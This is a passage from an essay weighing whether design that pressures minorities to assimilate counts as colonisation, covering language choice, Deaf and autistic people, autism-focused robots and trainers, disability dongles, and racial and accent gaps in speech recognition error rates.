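If shaping people is colonising, then every carpenter is a coloniser and the accusation is uninformative. This objection succeeds against the bare slogan "design colonises". In *Decolonising Computing?*, a talk at the Open University, Mustafa Ali likewise doubts that the idea of decolonising applies to everything.

The objection is weaker against particular charges. All taxes change what people buy, but we can still ask who bears the burden of a given tax. Similarly, everyone who uses a voice assistant adapts to it a little, but some people speak more clearly while others give up their accent. The four conditions for pressure to assimilate distinguish such cases, and a product can fail to meet them, as the One Laptop per Child machine did.

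Teachers in many countries used to make left-handed children write with their right hands. The norm belonged to the majority, the children suffered for not meeting it, nobody consulted them, and they could not leave. This was clearly pressure to conform, but hardly anyone would call it colonial. So a critic who proves that a design presses people to assimilate has not yet proved that it colonises them. The critic must also show that the design descends from colonial rule or that it involves something like rule in the present.

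### Choosing the dominant language

Táíwò opens his book with a story from his schooldays in Ìbàdàn, in Nigeria. Students from Cotonou, in what is now Bénin, came to stay for a week. The Nigerians practised their French and the visitors practised their English. On the last evening they discovered that nearly all of them were Yorùbá and could have been speaking their own language all week.

People may choose to learn a foreign language, and the rewards can be large. Azam, Chin and Prakash estimated in *The Returns to English-Language Skills in India* (2013) that men who spoke fluent English earned about a third more per hour than similar men who spoke none. If a parent picks an English-medium school for that reason, it is hard to see why a design theorist should call the result colonisation.

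One answer appeals to adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen used it to explain why very deprived people may report being content, and why a government should not take such reports as proof that they are well off. Used carelessly, the idea lets an outsider overrule anyone who disagrees. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), argues that women who veil under social pressure are often bargaining, with a clear view of what they gain and lose, and are neither dupes nor prisoners. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), restricts the term to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that we would expect the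 person to change in better ones. Preferring English for one's child would rarely qualify, since a parent may love Yorùbá as much as ever and still judge that English will be more useful to the child.

A better answer leaves people's preferences alone and looks at the sums. David Singh Grewal, in *Network Power* (2008), argues that a shared standard becomes more valuable as more people use it, until the choice to adopt it is free in form but has no acceptable alternative. A small model shows how this works. Say that a speaker values being understood by everyone at v and gets an extra h from using their own language. A share p of the people they deal with use only the dominant language, and the rest use only the speaker's own. Speaking the dominant language is then worth pv, and speaking their own is worth (1 − p)v + h. The speaker does better by switching when

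p > 1/2 + h/(2v).

If h is 0.4v, the threshold is 70%. When p is 75%, switching brings 0.75v and holding out brings 0.65v, so a sensible person switches. That raises p and gives the next person less reason to hold out. Each of them would have been better off, with 1.4v, if their own language had been the common one. The minority language disappears even though nobody in this model has a distorted preference or a colonised mind.

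In life most people learn both languages, which raises the question of who should bear the burden of learning. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), wants English to spread as a common language because it lets poorer people organise and argue across borders. He also thinks that native English speakers free-ride on everyone else's effort to learn it and owe something in return. His approach seems right for much of the design case, because it treats people's choices as genuine and asks whether the burden could be shared differently.

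So the objection works against critics who say that people who choose the dominant norm do not know their own interests, but it does not show that the terms of the choice are fair. With a product, researchers can test how far a choice depends on its terms. They could improve a speech recogniser until it handles a dialect as well as the standard, then see whether the dialect's speakers still change their voices. If they stop, they had been changing them because the recogniser handled their dialect badly. If they carry on, they may like speaking that way, or the pressure may come from somewhere other than the machine.

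### The charge of relativism

Critics of colonial design often say that some supposedly universal standard is only European. But critics who say this of every standard lose the basis for their own criticism. If norms hold only inside the culture that has them, the Canadian official who thought it right to remake Cree children was right by his own culture's norms, and outsiders can say only that theirs are different. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, made the general point in *Morality* (1972) that someone who moves from "each society has its own standards" to "so it is wrong to interfere with other societies" is using "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society.

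Some decolonial writing comes close to this. Mollema endorses the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos's openly paradoxical "general epistemology of the impossibility of a general epistemology". Quijano is more careful. He objects to one part of the world passing off its outlook as universal, and he hopes that exchange between cultures will produce a way of reasoning that can legitimately claim some universality.

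The best reply is that colonialism is wrong because it is a form of domination, so the critic doesn't need to rank cultures. In *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, a review of Táíwò, Hull (2023) describes colonial regimes as illegitimate governments that used military force from overseas to deny local people political and economic self-determination. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the political theorist Lea Ypi argues that the wrong is a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. On either account, Macdonald's schools would have been wrong even if English habits of thought had been better than Cree ones.

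The reply relies on at least one norm that holds across cultures, that people should have a say in the rules that bind them. That seems a small concession, and Táíwò would deny that it concedes the argument to Europe, since Africans were demanding government by consent from European officials who refused it. It is harder to decide whose say counts. In 1973 Jeannette Corbiere Lavell, an Anishinaabe woman, went to Canada's Supreme Court to challenge the rule that took Indian status from women who married men without it. The National Indian Brotherhood opposed her, partly because it feared that a ruling in her favour would endanger the rest of the Indian Act. Colonial officials had written the rule, but some Indigenous leaders were now defending it to protect their peoples' legal position. Lavell lost. A critic who cares about self-determination has to care about Lavell's as well as the group's,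 and there is no formula for weighing one against the other.

This reply also helps the critic of design only up to a point. A company that sells someone a phone does not govern that person. Talk of domination begins to fit when people can't realistically refuse a technology, for instance when a welfare office takes claims only through an automated voice line. The people who chose the speech recognition software then have some power over whether a claimant eats, and the claimant has none over them.

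### Deaf and autistic people

Disabled people belong to every nation, coloniser and colonised, and most grow up in families that do not share their disability. So it is unclear in what sense anyone could have colonised them.

Paddy Ladd, a Deaf British scholar, makes the best case for the word in *Understanding Deaf Culture* (2003). Ladd capitalises "Deaf" when referring to people who use a sign language and belong to a signing community. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan, nearly all of them hearing, voted that schools should teach deaf children through speech. Schools in Europe and North America then removed signing from the classroom, often by punishing children for it, and hearing people ran the institutions on which Deaf life depended. Ladd argues that this was colonialism against a linguistic minority by people who believed they were helping.

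Deaf schools that banned signing in class closely resemble Canada's residential schools, and in both, children went on using their language in the dormitories. But Cree children learned Cree at home, and the Canadian schools disrupted its transmission from one generation to the next. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so many of them first met people who signed at a residential deaf school. Closing such schools in the name of integration can therefore do more damage to a sign language than banning it in class.

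Ladd's claim fails on Tuck and Yang's definition, because nobody took Deaf land and a white Deaf Canadian is a settler. It is stronger on an account like Ypi's, since outsiders ruled a community's schools without its consent. Choice is also a weaker defence here than it was for the parent who wanted English. Hearing parents who decide that a deaf baby will grow up without sign are choosing for someone who may later want to belong to a community they have never met. These parents often act on medical advice and with great love, as did some supporters of oral teaching.

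The word fits autism more loosely. In *Decolonising autism*, Lechêne (2024), a Black autistic man who trains organisations in anti-racism, compares what scientists once wrote about Black people with what some now write about autistic people. He finds the same three assumptions in both: that what the dominant group cannot see does not exist, that what it cannot understand is deficient, and that what seems different is inferior. His most disturbing example is a 2005 paper that grouped "apes" and "children with autism" as lacking the motivation to share things psychologically with others.

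This shows that two groups of scientists reasoned badly in the same way, but not that the two cases are connected. Lechêne also takes decoloniality to be a struggle against all forms of oppressive power, which leaves him open to the triviality objection, because a word for every oppression cannot identify what is special about one. Part of his argument does show a connection. Diagnostic manuals treat limited eye contact as a symptom of autism, while in many African, Asian and Latin American cultures looking an elder in the eye is rude. If a clinic in Lagos applies a norm from an American manual to a Nigerian child because Nigerian medicine developed under British rule, "coloniality" is a fair word for it, but the word is an analogy when the child is autistic and lives in Ohio.

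His practical advice, such as working with autistic people on research and paying them for it, does not need the word "colonising". He also admits that any appeal to self-determination faces a difficulty, because autistic people who do not speak or who have learning disabilities may find it hard to make their wishes known, and somebody else will end up interpreting them. It is probably better for another autistic person to do this than a stranger, but it is still not the person's own account of what they want.

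### Other names for the same wrong

Several philosophers and lawyers have described what looks like the same wrong without referring to colonies. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young listed five forms of oppression, one of which, cultural imperialism, is very close to what the design critics mean. A dominant group treats its own experience and culture as the norm, which makes everyone else both invisible and marked out as different. The term is a metaphor from empire, but her definition does not depend on it. Young also criticised the ideal of assimilation, under which equality means treating everyone by the same standard. Previously excluded groups must then follow rules that others have already set, while the privileged continue to see those rules as neutral. Her remedy is political and includes guaranteed representation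 for oppressed groups in decisions that affect them.

Kenji Yoshino, an American law professor, borrowed the word "covering" from the sociologist Erving Goffman for his book *Covering* (2006). To cover is to tone down a disfavoured identity that other people already know about. Yoshino discusses Renee Rogers, a Black employee of American Airlines who challenged its rule against all-braided hairstyles. In 1981 a federal court sided with the airline, partly because she could change her hair. Yoshino argues that people who demand covering should have to give a better reason than a preference for conformity. In *Uncovering Talent* (2013), a survey of over 3,000 employees that he wrote with Christie Smith, 45% of straight white men said they covered too. Such a broad concept may win allies, but it is a poor measure of what one group does to another.

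Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways people can be wronged as knowers. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer believes them less because of prejudice about who they are. People suffer hermeneutical injustice when their society lacks the concepts they need to make sense of an experience, as women did with sexual harassment before anyone had named it. Testimonial injustice fits a researcher who discounts what autistic people say about autism better than it fits a speech recogniser, which has no prejudice and does not disbelieve anyone. Any prejudice or neglect would have to lie with the people who decided whose errors mattered.

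In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Young uses the word a little differently, for institutions that keep people from taking part in decisions about their own lives, but both accounts lead to the question of control.

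| Name for the wrong | What counts as the wrong | What would put it right | Needs a colonial history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler colonialism (Tuck and Yang) | Settlers hold Indigenous land | Returning it | Yes |
| Coloniality (Quijano) | A ranking that colonial rule created persists | Undoing the ranking in institutions and knowledge | Yes |
| Cultural imperialism (Young) | One group's culture passes for the neutral norm | Giving other groups a part in setting the norm | No |
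| Covering (Yoshino) | People must tone down who they are for no good reason | Making whoever demands it justify it | No |
| Epistemic injustice (Fricker) | Prejudice lowers a person's credibility, or shared concepts leave their experience out | Fairer hearing and better concepts | No |
| Domination (Pettit) | Someone holds unchecked power over others | Giving those others a means of control | No |

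The names lead to different remedies for the person on the Gulf Coast who puts on a "white voice" for Siri. Yoshino's approach would have Apple explain why its product needs that voice, and the company would presumably say that it doesn't and promise better training data. Young would want speakers of the dialect to help decide what counts as good enough recognition. Someone worried about domination would first ask how much the person depends on Siri, and might leave the company alone if the person depends on it little. On Quijano's account, the ranking of the two voices is far older than the phone, and a perfect recogniser would leave most of it in place because employers and landlords also judge people by their accents.

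The colonial vocabulary mainly adds that last observation, and it is worth keeping where someone can show the history. A critic who cannot show it loses little by saying instead that a design presses people to assimilate, which is easier to prove and still a serious charge. Ladd's comparison is illuminating as an analogy. "Decolonise" should probably be reserved for matters of land and self-government, and for undoing hierarchies that someone has traced to colonial rule.

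## Treating a group's difference as the problem to solve

In 2019 *The New York Times* publicised Stanford University research into whether Google Glass, a small computer worn as glasses, could help teach autistic children to make eye contact and recognise emotions. Conforming was the purpose of this project, whereas the voice assistants in Atlanta seem to press people to conform by accident. Somebody had already decided that the problem was how the children looked at people. If the project had started with teachers who mistake a child's averted gaze for inattention, it would have produced something quite different.

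A project usually comes to treat a difference as the problem in three steps. First, a funder or designer describes the difference as a deficit, which critics call deficit framing. To find out whether its product works, the team then measures how closely people come to resemble the majority, for example by counting seconds of eye contact in autistic people. After that, only a product that trains the person can do well, because a more patient teacher would not raise the number. An engineer who joins late may work to improve that number without ever having thought of autistic people as defective.

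Most of the research on this route concerns autistic people, who communicate and sense the world differently from neurotypical people (people with the kind of mind a society treats as standard).

### Two models of disability

Under the medical model, a disability is a fault in a person's body or mind, and the right response is to diagnose and treat it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual takes this view of autism, which it defines partly by "deficits in social communication". Under the social model, usually credited to the British sociologist Mike Oliver, people have impairments, but society disables them by failing to accommodate them. For example, if a wheelchair user cannot get into a library because it has steps, a ramp solves the problem without changing the person.

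Critics of the social model say it neglects pain and other bodily difficulties that ramps cannot remove, though Oliver denied ever meaning it to. Autism raises a further difficulty. Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research*, point out that removing steps is fairly straightforward, while autistic people's needs vary by person and situation, and other people cannot see them.

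Advocates of neurodiversity regard autism, dyslexia and similar conditions as part of the ordinary variety of human minds. Many of them reject the strict forms of both the medical and social models of disability. They attribute disability to a poor fit between a person and what the people around them expect (Schuck, Tagavi and colleagues, *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention*, 2021). Either side can change to improve the fit, so a designer who accepts this view has to explain why the autistic person should be the one to do so.

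### Masking and the double empathy problem

Masking is when an autistic person works to hide autistic traits to pass as neurotypical. It can mean rehearsing small talk, forcing eye contact, or sitting still when rocking would make a noisy room bearable. For *"Putting on My Best Normal"* (2017), Laura Hull and colleagues asked 92 autistic adults about masking. Participants masked to fit in and connect with people, but it exhausted many of them and unsettled some people's sense of who they were. *Risk markers for suicidality in autistic adults* (Cassidy et al., 2018) found that those who masked more also reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though a survey like this cannot show which came first. *Autism and the double empathy problem* (Mitchell, Sheppard and Cassidy, 2021) suggests that the harm could arise because the neurotypical majority misreads autistic people and treats them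 accordingly, harming their mental health.

An eye-contact trainer teaches one of the skills used in masking. A trial that measures only eye contact would record a success even if the training exhausted the child.

Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, argued in 2012 that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each is failing to grasp how the other sees things, though only one of them gets a diagnosis. He called this the double empathy problem. If he is right, training the autistic person addresses at most half of it.

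In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea with a version of the game of telephone. A researcher told a story to one person, who retold it to the next, until it had passed through a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more.

This result has not fully held up. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more diverse participants in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, and mixed chains did as well as the others. The new participants and small changes in method may explain the difference, according to the Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project*. Livingston and colleagues also criticise the theory itself, arguing in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that the concept is poorly defined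 and that researchers conflate it with several other concepts. Bollen and van Grunsven reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that it is an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research.

The case against deficit framing does not depend much on whether mixed chains lose details. In both experiments, autistic people passed information to one another as well as anyone else did, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication. However, the task is narrow and requires adults who can retell a story, so it is weak evidence about children who do not speak. In the 2025 study, rapport also improved when people knew whether their partner was autistic. This was a change to the setting and required no training, although outside a laboratory an autistic person may have good reasons not to tell others.

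### What researchers build for autistic children

Spiel and colleagues studied the purposes of technology for autistic children. In April 2017 they searched thirteen databases and journals and found 2,083 items. They kept 318 papers after reading the abstracts, and eventually read 185 in full, covering 148 projects. Each paper had to be longer than five pages and describe the design or evaluation of a technology for autistic children under ten. The team developed categories of purpose as they read, placing some papers in more than one, and then examined the papers' language for assumptions about the children.

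| Purpose | Papers | Typical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Social skills | 89 | Games, robots and virtual reality that teach conversation, joint attention or the reading of facial expressions |
| Therapy | 31 | Robots that help a therapist, software that supports a set programme |
| Behaviour analysis | 25 | Cameras and wearable sensors that record the child for adults to interpret |
| Education | 25 | Stories, science lessons, tools for learning how to learn |
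| Assistive technology | 22 | Communication aids that speak when a child presses a picture, visual timetables |
| Well-being | 7 | Rooms full of lights and sounds to explore, objects made with a particular child |

Nearly half of the papers in the collection were about social skills, and the technologies they described taught autistic children how neurotypical adults expect them to interact. Only one paper described a technology for teaching other people about autistic children, a digital storytelling project for classmates.

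The children had little say in the design. In 76.2% of the papers, researchers based their designs on what they had read about the subject. Autistic children took part in the design in 7.6% of papers and helped to decide what the technology should be for in 1.6%. Researchers most often evaluated a product by watching children use it. Some robots that children took for playmates also monitored how they played. Spiel and colleagues conclude that although the children are usually the ones using the technology, it mainly meets the needs of the adults around them, and the children's own experiences come second.

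Adults decide what all small children learn, and nobody consults a six-year-old about a reading app. Spiel and colleagues accept that adults set the terms for other children too, but say that autistic children have even less power. A reading app also teaches a child to do something new, whereas a child taught to make eye contact may already listen well while looking at the floor. Some autistic people describe eye contact as painful.

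The categories depend on the judgement of the researchers, who disclose their own interest. Two of them worked on OutsideTheBox, which accounts for four of the seven well-being papers, so the example they most approve of is partly their own. A larger limitation is that they studied research papers, and many of the prototypes probably never reached a child's home. Much of the pressure on children is likely to come from the therapies that some of this technology supports. Six of the papers concern applied behaviour analysis, in which therapists analyse what a child does and reinforce the behaviour they want, sometimes for up to 36 hours a week.

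When a child gets such a technology, it meets the four conditions for assimilation pressure more fully than a voice assistant does. Meeting the norm is the product's stated goal, the child has to make the effort, hardly any children help choose the goal, and a six-year-old cannot cancel the therapy.

### Robots and their makers

The pattern continued after 2017. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed 142 papers on robots for autistic people from 2016 to 2022. About 93% of them used the medical model of autism, and 86% placed the whole burden of overcoming misunderstandings on the autistic person. In most of the 76 studies with humanlike robots, the robot acted as a mentor, modelling human behavior for autistic people. About 86% of the studies that reported ages included no adults. Rizvi, who is autistic, complains in UC San Diego's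 *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* that nearly 90% of these researchers never asked autistic people whether they needed the technology.

The 93% partly follows from how Rizvi sorted the papers. Any paper that proposed a robot for diagnosis, treatment or therapy counted as taking the medical model, even if the robot had been planned entirely with autistic adults. The figures on who took part do not have this weakness, and other work supports them. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (2024) covers twelve reviews of the field published since 2020 and finds only one that seriously considers the research priorities autistic people set for themselves. Beyond autism, *Bigger than the EAR BOX* (2026) describes similar findings about technology for people with ADHD, and about thirty years of research on ageing that mostly treated getting old as a problem for technology to manage.

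In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) explored why people who build humanlike AI start from the neurotypical norm. They interviewed and surveyed 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States, twice each, who work on robots, chatbots and other humanlike AI. Nearly all had overlooked how a machine designed to seem human might shape users' ideas of normal communication. Some had also built into their work neurotypical assumptions about which behaviours distinguish a person from a bot. Several did not regard accessibility as their responsibility, and those who did often lacked funding or organisational support.

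A sample of sixteen people cannot represent an industry, but this is one of the few studies that look directly at how makers think. Its findings point to oversights and tight budgets more than to any wish to change autistic people. The same oversights could affect far more people through general chatbots, which some autistic people now ask how to word a message.

### Gloves and dongles

In 2016 two undergraduates at the University of Washington won a $10,000 prize for gloves that turned American Sign Language into speech. Sensors recorded the position and movement of the hands, a computer matched them to a word, and a loudspeaker spoke it. Engineers have been building gloves like these since the 1980s. Deaf people and linguists have objected that signers also use the face, the body and the space around them for grammar, so gloves miss much of the language. The deaf person also has to wear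 the equipment, the hearing person doesn't have to learn any signs, and the gloves don't help the deaf person follow the reply.

Such gloves appear in an illustration to *Disability Dongle*, an essay by Liz Jackson, Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams on CASTAC's anthropology of technology blog. Jackson coined the term in 2019 for a device that wins attention and prizes as a solution "for" disabled people despite their valid concerns about it. A dongle is an adaptor, and a disability dongle adapts a person to a system that nobody proposes to change. The essay also gives the Stanford glasses as an example.

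Their main case is Lechal, an Indian company's shoe that vibrates to guide blind walkers. The company complained in its marketing that the white cane had changed little in a hundred years. Blind people had kept the cane because it was reliable and fairly cheap. A few months after the launch, students in Texas appeared on ABC News for inventing much the same shoe, which one of them demonstrated in a blindfold. Verified buyers gave Lechal an average of 2.5 stars out of five, and its shop listings no longer work.

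"Disability Dongle" is less persuasive about later shoes for blind people. The Austrian Innomake costs €3,200, and one of the partners in the business is visually impaired. Jackson and colleagues argue that designers bring in disabled people to validate a use the designers have already imagined. That may be so, but if a product can be called a disability dongle however much disabled people were involved in making it, the term no longer distinguishes good devices from bad ones. Blind customers can judge the shoe by deciding whether to buy and wear it.

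A dongle that nobody uses does not pressure anyone to assimilate, but it still does harm. It brings its designers money and prestige, and it leaves the public with the idea that deafness or blindness is a problem for a clever student to solve.

### A fair tool with a bad purpose

Suppose a company found that its eye-contact trainer worked better for white boys than for Black girls. A fairness auditor might ask the company to add data from more Black girls until the results matched. The girls would then learn to mask as thoroughly as the boys.

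In *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes examine software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. It learns from children already diagnosed, so it is likely to miss girls and children from ethnic minorities. They argue that better data could correct this, but the software would still add a computer's authority to the doctor's and leave patients with even less standing to describe themselves. Bennett and Keyes also doubt that an earlier diagnosis is always better, since the label can lead to harmful therapies. They make a similar argument about software that describes the world to blind people through a camera. A fair version would recognise objects as well in poor homes as in rich ones, but it would still move judgement from the blind person to a company's product and make surveillance technology look benevolent.

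They grant that fairness is better than doing nothing, which matters because access to support often depends on a diagnosis. Spiel and colleagues report that clinicians overlook many women and non-binary people, with severe consequences. Equally early diagnosis for everyone would have been a real gain for a woman who learned only at forty why school was so hard. It probably makes sense to ask first whether a tool should exist, and to insist on fairness if it should.

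Os Keyes, one of the two, extended the point about standing in *Automating Autism* (2020), an analysis of how AI researchers write about autistic people. Much of this writing assumes that autistic people lack social understanding, which can make them seem unable to speak for themselves. If someone disputes a system's diagnosis, the diagnosis then gives others a reason to discount what they say. Miranda Fricker would call this testimonial injustice.

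In *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), Rua Williams, who teaches design at Purdue University, blames a deeper habit of mind. Eugenics was the movement that tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. In *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, an interview about the book, Williams uses "metaeugenics" for beliefs about which lives are worth living that persist in everyday attitudes. People who hold these beliefs assume that a disabled person's most urgent need is correction toward a norm, so they do not think of projects that would change the environment instead. Williams also objects to people who work hard at making a system fair without asking whether its basic design causes harm. In a review of the book, Riffer praises it for showing how AI systems reproduce old eugenic myths about intelligence and hierarchy.

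Part of this history is well documented. American officials used intelligence tests to pick people for forced sterilisation, and Hans Asperger, after whom Asperger's syndrome was named, cooperated with the Nazi programme that killed disabled children. But a speech therapist who helps a child ask for water is not continuing the eugenicists' work. The term "metaeugenics" has the same weakness as "colonising", because it is much easier to show that two practices are alike than that they are connected.

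In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to turn such criticism into guidance. "Crip" is a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed. The paper asks AI researchers to expose who gets to define disability, to treat what disabled people know as knowledge, and to recognise the work disabled people do to make things accessible. For example, developers often judge sign-language AI against hearing interpreters, when they could build it on the way deaf people sign. A system could help autistic people identify and manage the sounds or lights that overwhelm them, instead of training them to act neurotypical. Tang and colleagues say they are offering starting points, not a method. Two teams could therefore follow the guidance faithfully and build opposite things, though both would have to treat disabled people as experts.

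### Benefit, harm and what people ask for

Many autistic people and their families want some of the help that these critics distrust. Rizvi notes that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills, and many say they are lonely. Parents are more likely than autistic people to want a cure, though many parents support neurodiversity. According to Schuck and colleagues, many advocates who support neurodiversity still accept intervention if it is respectful, teaches useful skills and improves the person's life as the person sees it.

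Communication aids are the clearest case. Spiel and colleagues say that these devices embody the medical model, because they exist to make up for what a child supposedly lacks, and that they limit the child to whatever words the designers put in. The limited vocabulary is a fault that designers can fix. Otherwise the criticism seems harsh, because the devices let a child say that their stomach hurts.

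Behavioural therapy for autistic children is harder to judge. In the 1960s and 1970s, therapists used electric shocks and slaps to change the children's behaviour, and conceded that these caused fear. In 1987 the psychologist Ivar Lovaas reported that 47% of children who had 40 hours of therapy a week reached normal cognitive scores and ordinary schooling, against 2% of a comparison group. Other researchers have widely criticised that study. Schuck and colleagues find evidence that traditional behavioural therapy has some benefits for language, social functioning and daily living. There is very little experimental evidence on how the children fare as adults, and researchers seldom record harms. Some autistic adults describe the therapy as traumatic, and nobody knows how common their experience is.

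Schuck and colleagues recommend newer therapies that follow the child's own interests in everyday settings, and they want autistic people to help set the goals. Three of the eleven authors are autistic. Most of the eleven had worked as clinicians at a centre that provides such therapy and that one of them directs, so they have an interest in defending it. They disclose this and admit that the newer methods still need a lot of improvement.

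The evidence on robots is mixed. HealthDay's *Robot Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 69 and 63 young children. In the efficacy trial, twelve sessions with a robot did as well as conventional treatment. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pools five small trials with 151 autistic children and finds an average gain in social communication of 0.45 standard deviations, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.52 to 1.42, so the robots may have had no effect or even done some harm. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, covers 304 studies from 2001 to 2024 and finds limited evidence that benefits last or carry over to other settings. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* describes a trial in which children gained more emotionally from a live dog than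 from a robot dog, though some responded strongly to the robot.

A robot that matches a therapist could be valuable where therapists are scarce. But the pooled trials measured things like eye contact, gestures and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). Joint attention helps children learn to talk, but more eye contact may show only that a child has become more typical.

One way to tell useful training from pressure to conform is to ask whether a skill would still be worth having if other people stopped penalising its absence. Crossing a road safely would be, as would having some way to ask for food, but making eye contact mostly would not. Interview training falls in between, because a candidate who learns to look at the panel may get work this year, while employers may take decades to change. Someone who chooses that training is making an informed choice, but employers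 should be the ones to adapt.

### Counterventions

In *Counterventions*, Williams, Boyd and Gilbert (2023) question the assumption that intervention is urgent, necessary and meant to cure. They reread past autism projects sympathetically, looking for principles that could guide a different kind of work. They offer researchers who design interventions an alternative, the countervention, which contests the usual approach by giving the community and the participants priority in deciding what to study, how the technology works and what the results mean.

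With the Stanford glasses, this approach would start by asking autistic people whether eye contact matters to them. Some might want to practise it. Others might want their teachers to learn that looking away helps them listen, in which case the product would be for the teachers. Autistic people would also choose the measure of success, which might be how tired a child is after school.

Some projects already focus on the neurotypical person in the conversation. *NeuroBridge* (2025) uses generative AI to help neurotypical people take an autistic person's perspective and gives them feedback on how they communicate. Rizvi tested a course for non-autistic people on handling misunderstandings and found that it could lead to more equitable communication. OutsideTheBox made a "Thinking Machine" for reflecting on intense moments, good or bad, an idea that came from work with a six-year-old. These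 projects are small, and there is little evidence yet on whether they have a lasting effect on how neurotypical people behave.

Designers also have to find a buyer, who is often the carer. Gibson and Williams (2022) observe in *Who's in Charge?* that designers of home technology for disabled people typically treat the carer as the user, and build systems to detect threats, wandering and "problem behaviors". Some of the carers' fears are justified. An autistic child who runs toward traffic needs protection whatever anyone thinks of the medical model, and a parent who buys a door alarm is not trying to make the child neurotypical. Designers could still ask what the child is running from. If it is a noise in the house, the family can deal with that as well as installing the alarm.

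## Making people adapt in order to be recognised

An eye-contact trainer is meant to change people, but a speech recogniser can do so without anyone intending it. It works best on speech like the recordings its makers collected, so its errors mainly affect people who speak differently, who then adapt their speech or do without it. Software that infers feelings or attention from faces creates the same problem.

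### From recordings to a transcript

Building a speech recogniser usually starts with thousands of hours of recordings and their written transcripts. A program cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. In older systems, an acoustic model learns which speech sounds those measurements suggest, and a separate language model learns from written text which words tend to follow one another. A search program then picks the sentence with the best combined score from the two models. Many newer systems use a single network that learns both kinds of pattern and turns sound directly into text.

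A speech recognition system can make errors with a dialect's sounds or its grammar. African American English has consistent rules of its own. Many of its speakers pronounce "test" as "tes'", and they may say "she happy" where a speaker of standard English says "she is happy". If the system's training recordings contain little of this speech, it may choose the wrong word or add an "is" that the speaker didn't say.

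Engineers measure the result with the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a human one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with another word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person actually spoke. Suppose someone says "She at the clinic on Green Street until noon today", which is ten words, and the machine writes "She is at clinic on Green Street until June today". It has added "is", dropped "the" and replaced "noon" with "June", so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. All three errors count the same, though only "June" would make somebody miss an appointment. If the human transcriber had changed the sentence to standard English, the added "is" would not have counted as an error.

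The tolerable error rate depends on the task. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, an article on transcribing police interviews, cites Microsoft's guidance that 5–10% is good, 20% is acceptable and 30% or more is poor. It also cites research finding that at 30%, correcting a machine's transcript takes as long as typing one from scratch.

### The gap in 2020 and since

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. On Microsoft's scale, 35% is poor and 19% is acceptable. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips,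 compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. Vocabulary could not explain it, because the systems' word lists covered 98–99% of the words both groups used. The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers tested similar public ones. These predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better overall, even though they rated "he's a pastor" as far more likely than "he a pastor". The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. This suggested that the problem lay in the acoustic models, and so probably in the recordings used to train them.

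One weakness was that the Black speakers came from three places in the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, and different research projects had recorded them. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) later found that recording practices at the eastern sites did affect accuracy. But recording quality does not seem to explain such gaps in general. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted for background noise in a different collection of speech, and the differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 tests and grew by 15% on average. The adjustment could not account for echo or distortion.

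Companies have since trained much larger systems on far more speech, but this has not reliably narrowed the gap. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who had learned English as a second language. For each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems recognised least accurately. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese against American speakers. It shrank significantly in only two sets, and in one of those, the British and Irish recordings, it has started to widen again with the latest releases.

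These are worst cases by design, and they compare systems from different companies. The largest drop, 65 points for speakers of the Ugandan language Nkore, came from switching from OpenAI's Whisper to a Meta system built for over a thousand languages, and nobody using Whisper had to switch. But the standard tests would not have revealed the drop to a developer who did. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the makers' own reports took any account of a range of accents.

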